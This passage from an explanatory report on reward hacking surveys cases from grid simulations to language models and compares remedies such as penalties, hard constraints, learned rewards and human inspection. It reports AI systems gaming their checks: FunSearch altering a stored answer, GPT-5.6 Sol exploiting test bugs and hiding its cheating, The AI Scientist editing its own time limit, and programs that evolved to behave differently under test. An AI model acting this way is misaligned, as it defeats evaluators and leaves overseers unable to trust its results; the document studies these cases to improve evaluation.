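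| Final 40-step episode | Sensor reward only | With penalty and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

Osei proves a simple identity that explains why the penalty works. Every piece of dirt that stops being visible ends up in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's possession, so

rise in sensor reading = deliveries + cost,

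where the cost counts one for each of the last two outcomes. Subtracting twice the cost leaves deliveries minus cost, apart from discounting and an extra reward for moving towards dirt or the bin. The agent never receives the true reward directly, but the penalty gives it something very close. A hard limit of *K* on the cost would guarantee at least the rise in the sensor reading minus *K* deliveries, though Osei did not train an agent with such a limit.

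The experiment is weak evidence that the penalty alone caused the improvement. Osei reports one agent of each kind on one layout, and the second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. The honest examples seem to have mattered a good deal, because in an earlier version, where newer experience overwrote them in the agent's memory, its performance fell back towards that of the first agent.

Osei's account also has small inconsistencies. The first agent's reading of 23 is three above the starting value of 20, but Osei's check of the identity lists a rise of two. Osei also writes that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but its cost of 1 with no covering means it must have finished with one piece undelivered.

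### Language models

Language models can exploit the program that checks their work as well as the task itself. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write programs and keeps the ones that score best. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch once found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered that answer to make the task easier. In another system, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that described simple code as requiring advanced skills, and the second labelled the code accordingly. The researchers fixed this by giving the second model the code without its comments.

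Evaluators now encounter this problem in routine testing. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

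METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. The other two treatments gave very different results, which R&D World lists:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
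| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

None of these ways of scoring the attempts is clearly right. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every attempt as a failure may underestimate it. Leaving the attempts out discards data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Its comparison between models covers only the cheating it detected, so a model that hid its cheating better would look more honest. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

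### What does not carry over from the grids

In a cellular automaton, the designer knows the complete rules and can replay a run to see which cells earned the reward. Nobody can trace a language model's answer in such detail, and the computer it works on has many more parts that could affect the score. But knowing the rules does not reveal every consequence. Davis knew the automaton's rules and wrote the reward code, and was still unpleasantly surprised by the resets.

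In a grid, the best possible score can sometimes be proved. Elkies's theorem limits a still life on a wrapping board to a density of one half, so a program that reported 60 percent must contain a mistake. METR had no comparable limit to show that 270 hours was impossible. But even a proven limit can only show how well an optimiser did on the proxy. Stripes reach a density of exactly one half even if they are not the pattern anyone wanted.

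No pattern or agent in the grid cases had any representation of the person or program evaluating it. Some language models can at least recognise that they are being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus was given the task of finding a sentence about pizza toppings hidden among unrelated documents. It found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or to test its attention.

An optimiser can still exploit an evaluator without understanding it. In a 2001 experiment, Wilke and colleagues tested self-copying computer programs in isolation and removed mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. This behaviour required repeated exposure to the same test to evolve. A model that can infer from context that it is being tested might do so on its first test, so experience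 with grids is a poor guide to how well a hidden test would work.

### Comparing the remedies

Adding terms to a metric can help when the available policies are limited. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Adding the bedroom to the score makes it unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen. But if the robot can act at random, the score is hackable again, because cleaning the attic half the time scores higher than always cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

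In practice, changing the reward sometimes works and sometimes leads to a new exploit. An agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar screens in Pokémon Red stayed in the first town to watch animated flowers and water. Raising the threshold for novelty was enough to get it moving. In StarCraft, removing the extra reward for damage prevented the shield trick, but the agents then learned to leave the area where they had control. The game's own AI took over and fought well enough to earn the reward for them. The researchers fixed this by preventing the game's AI from taking over, though they could instead have penalised the agents whenever it did.

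Constraints are most reliable when they make an exploit impossible instead of penalising it. Flow-Lenia conserves mass exactly, so no pattern in it can explode. When an agent controlling a fusion reactor used magnetic coils in a way that strained the machine, the researchers removed its control of those coils, and it learned to work without them. A penalty leaves the exploit available and can create a new one, as the starting-state penalty in SafeLife did. Even physical barriers can fail if the simulation has bugs. After the hide-and-seek researchers put up walls, the hiders pushed ramps through them. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own experiments, responded to a two-hour limit by editing its code to allow four hours.

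Designers also have to know what to forbid. Osei could write an exact penalty because the environment had only two ways to cheat, both deliberately built in.

A learned reward needs no formula, because a program infers the reward from human choices or other feedback. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues accepted that people using learned rewards had usually avoided hacking by taking some care, but argued that the rewards were almost certainly hackable. In one case, a team at OpenAI trained a language model too hard against a learned measure of positive sentiment, and the model steered every story towards a wedding party. Another group searched for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers, but found many that only fooled the program judging safety. The group switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time, and this judge was harder to fool.

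*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more modest guarantee. It proves that a repaired reward is unhackable for a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. The repaired and true rewards can still disagree about other policies, but the guarantee rules out the outcome a user would fear most, in which the best policy for the repaired reward scores higher than the reference on that reward but worse on the true one.

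A better learned reward can also help an agent find faults unrelated to that reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers used a reward based on a language model's assessments of progress to guide an agent searching for a character called the Oracle. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, an unprecedented rate, but it did so by eating a mould that made it hallucinate until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The program counted this as success. The researchers suspected that earlier agents had not explored enough to find this trick.

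People catch many exploits that a score does not reveal. The StarCraft researchers thought training was going well until they watched the agents play. However, people can only judge what they see. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

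Since people are too slow to score every candidate in a large search, Lohn and Reggia inspected only the best rule from each run. Inspection stopped trivial replicators from counting as successes but could not recover a good replicator that the fitness function had ranked below a bad one.
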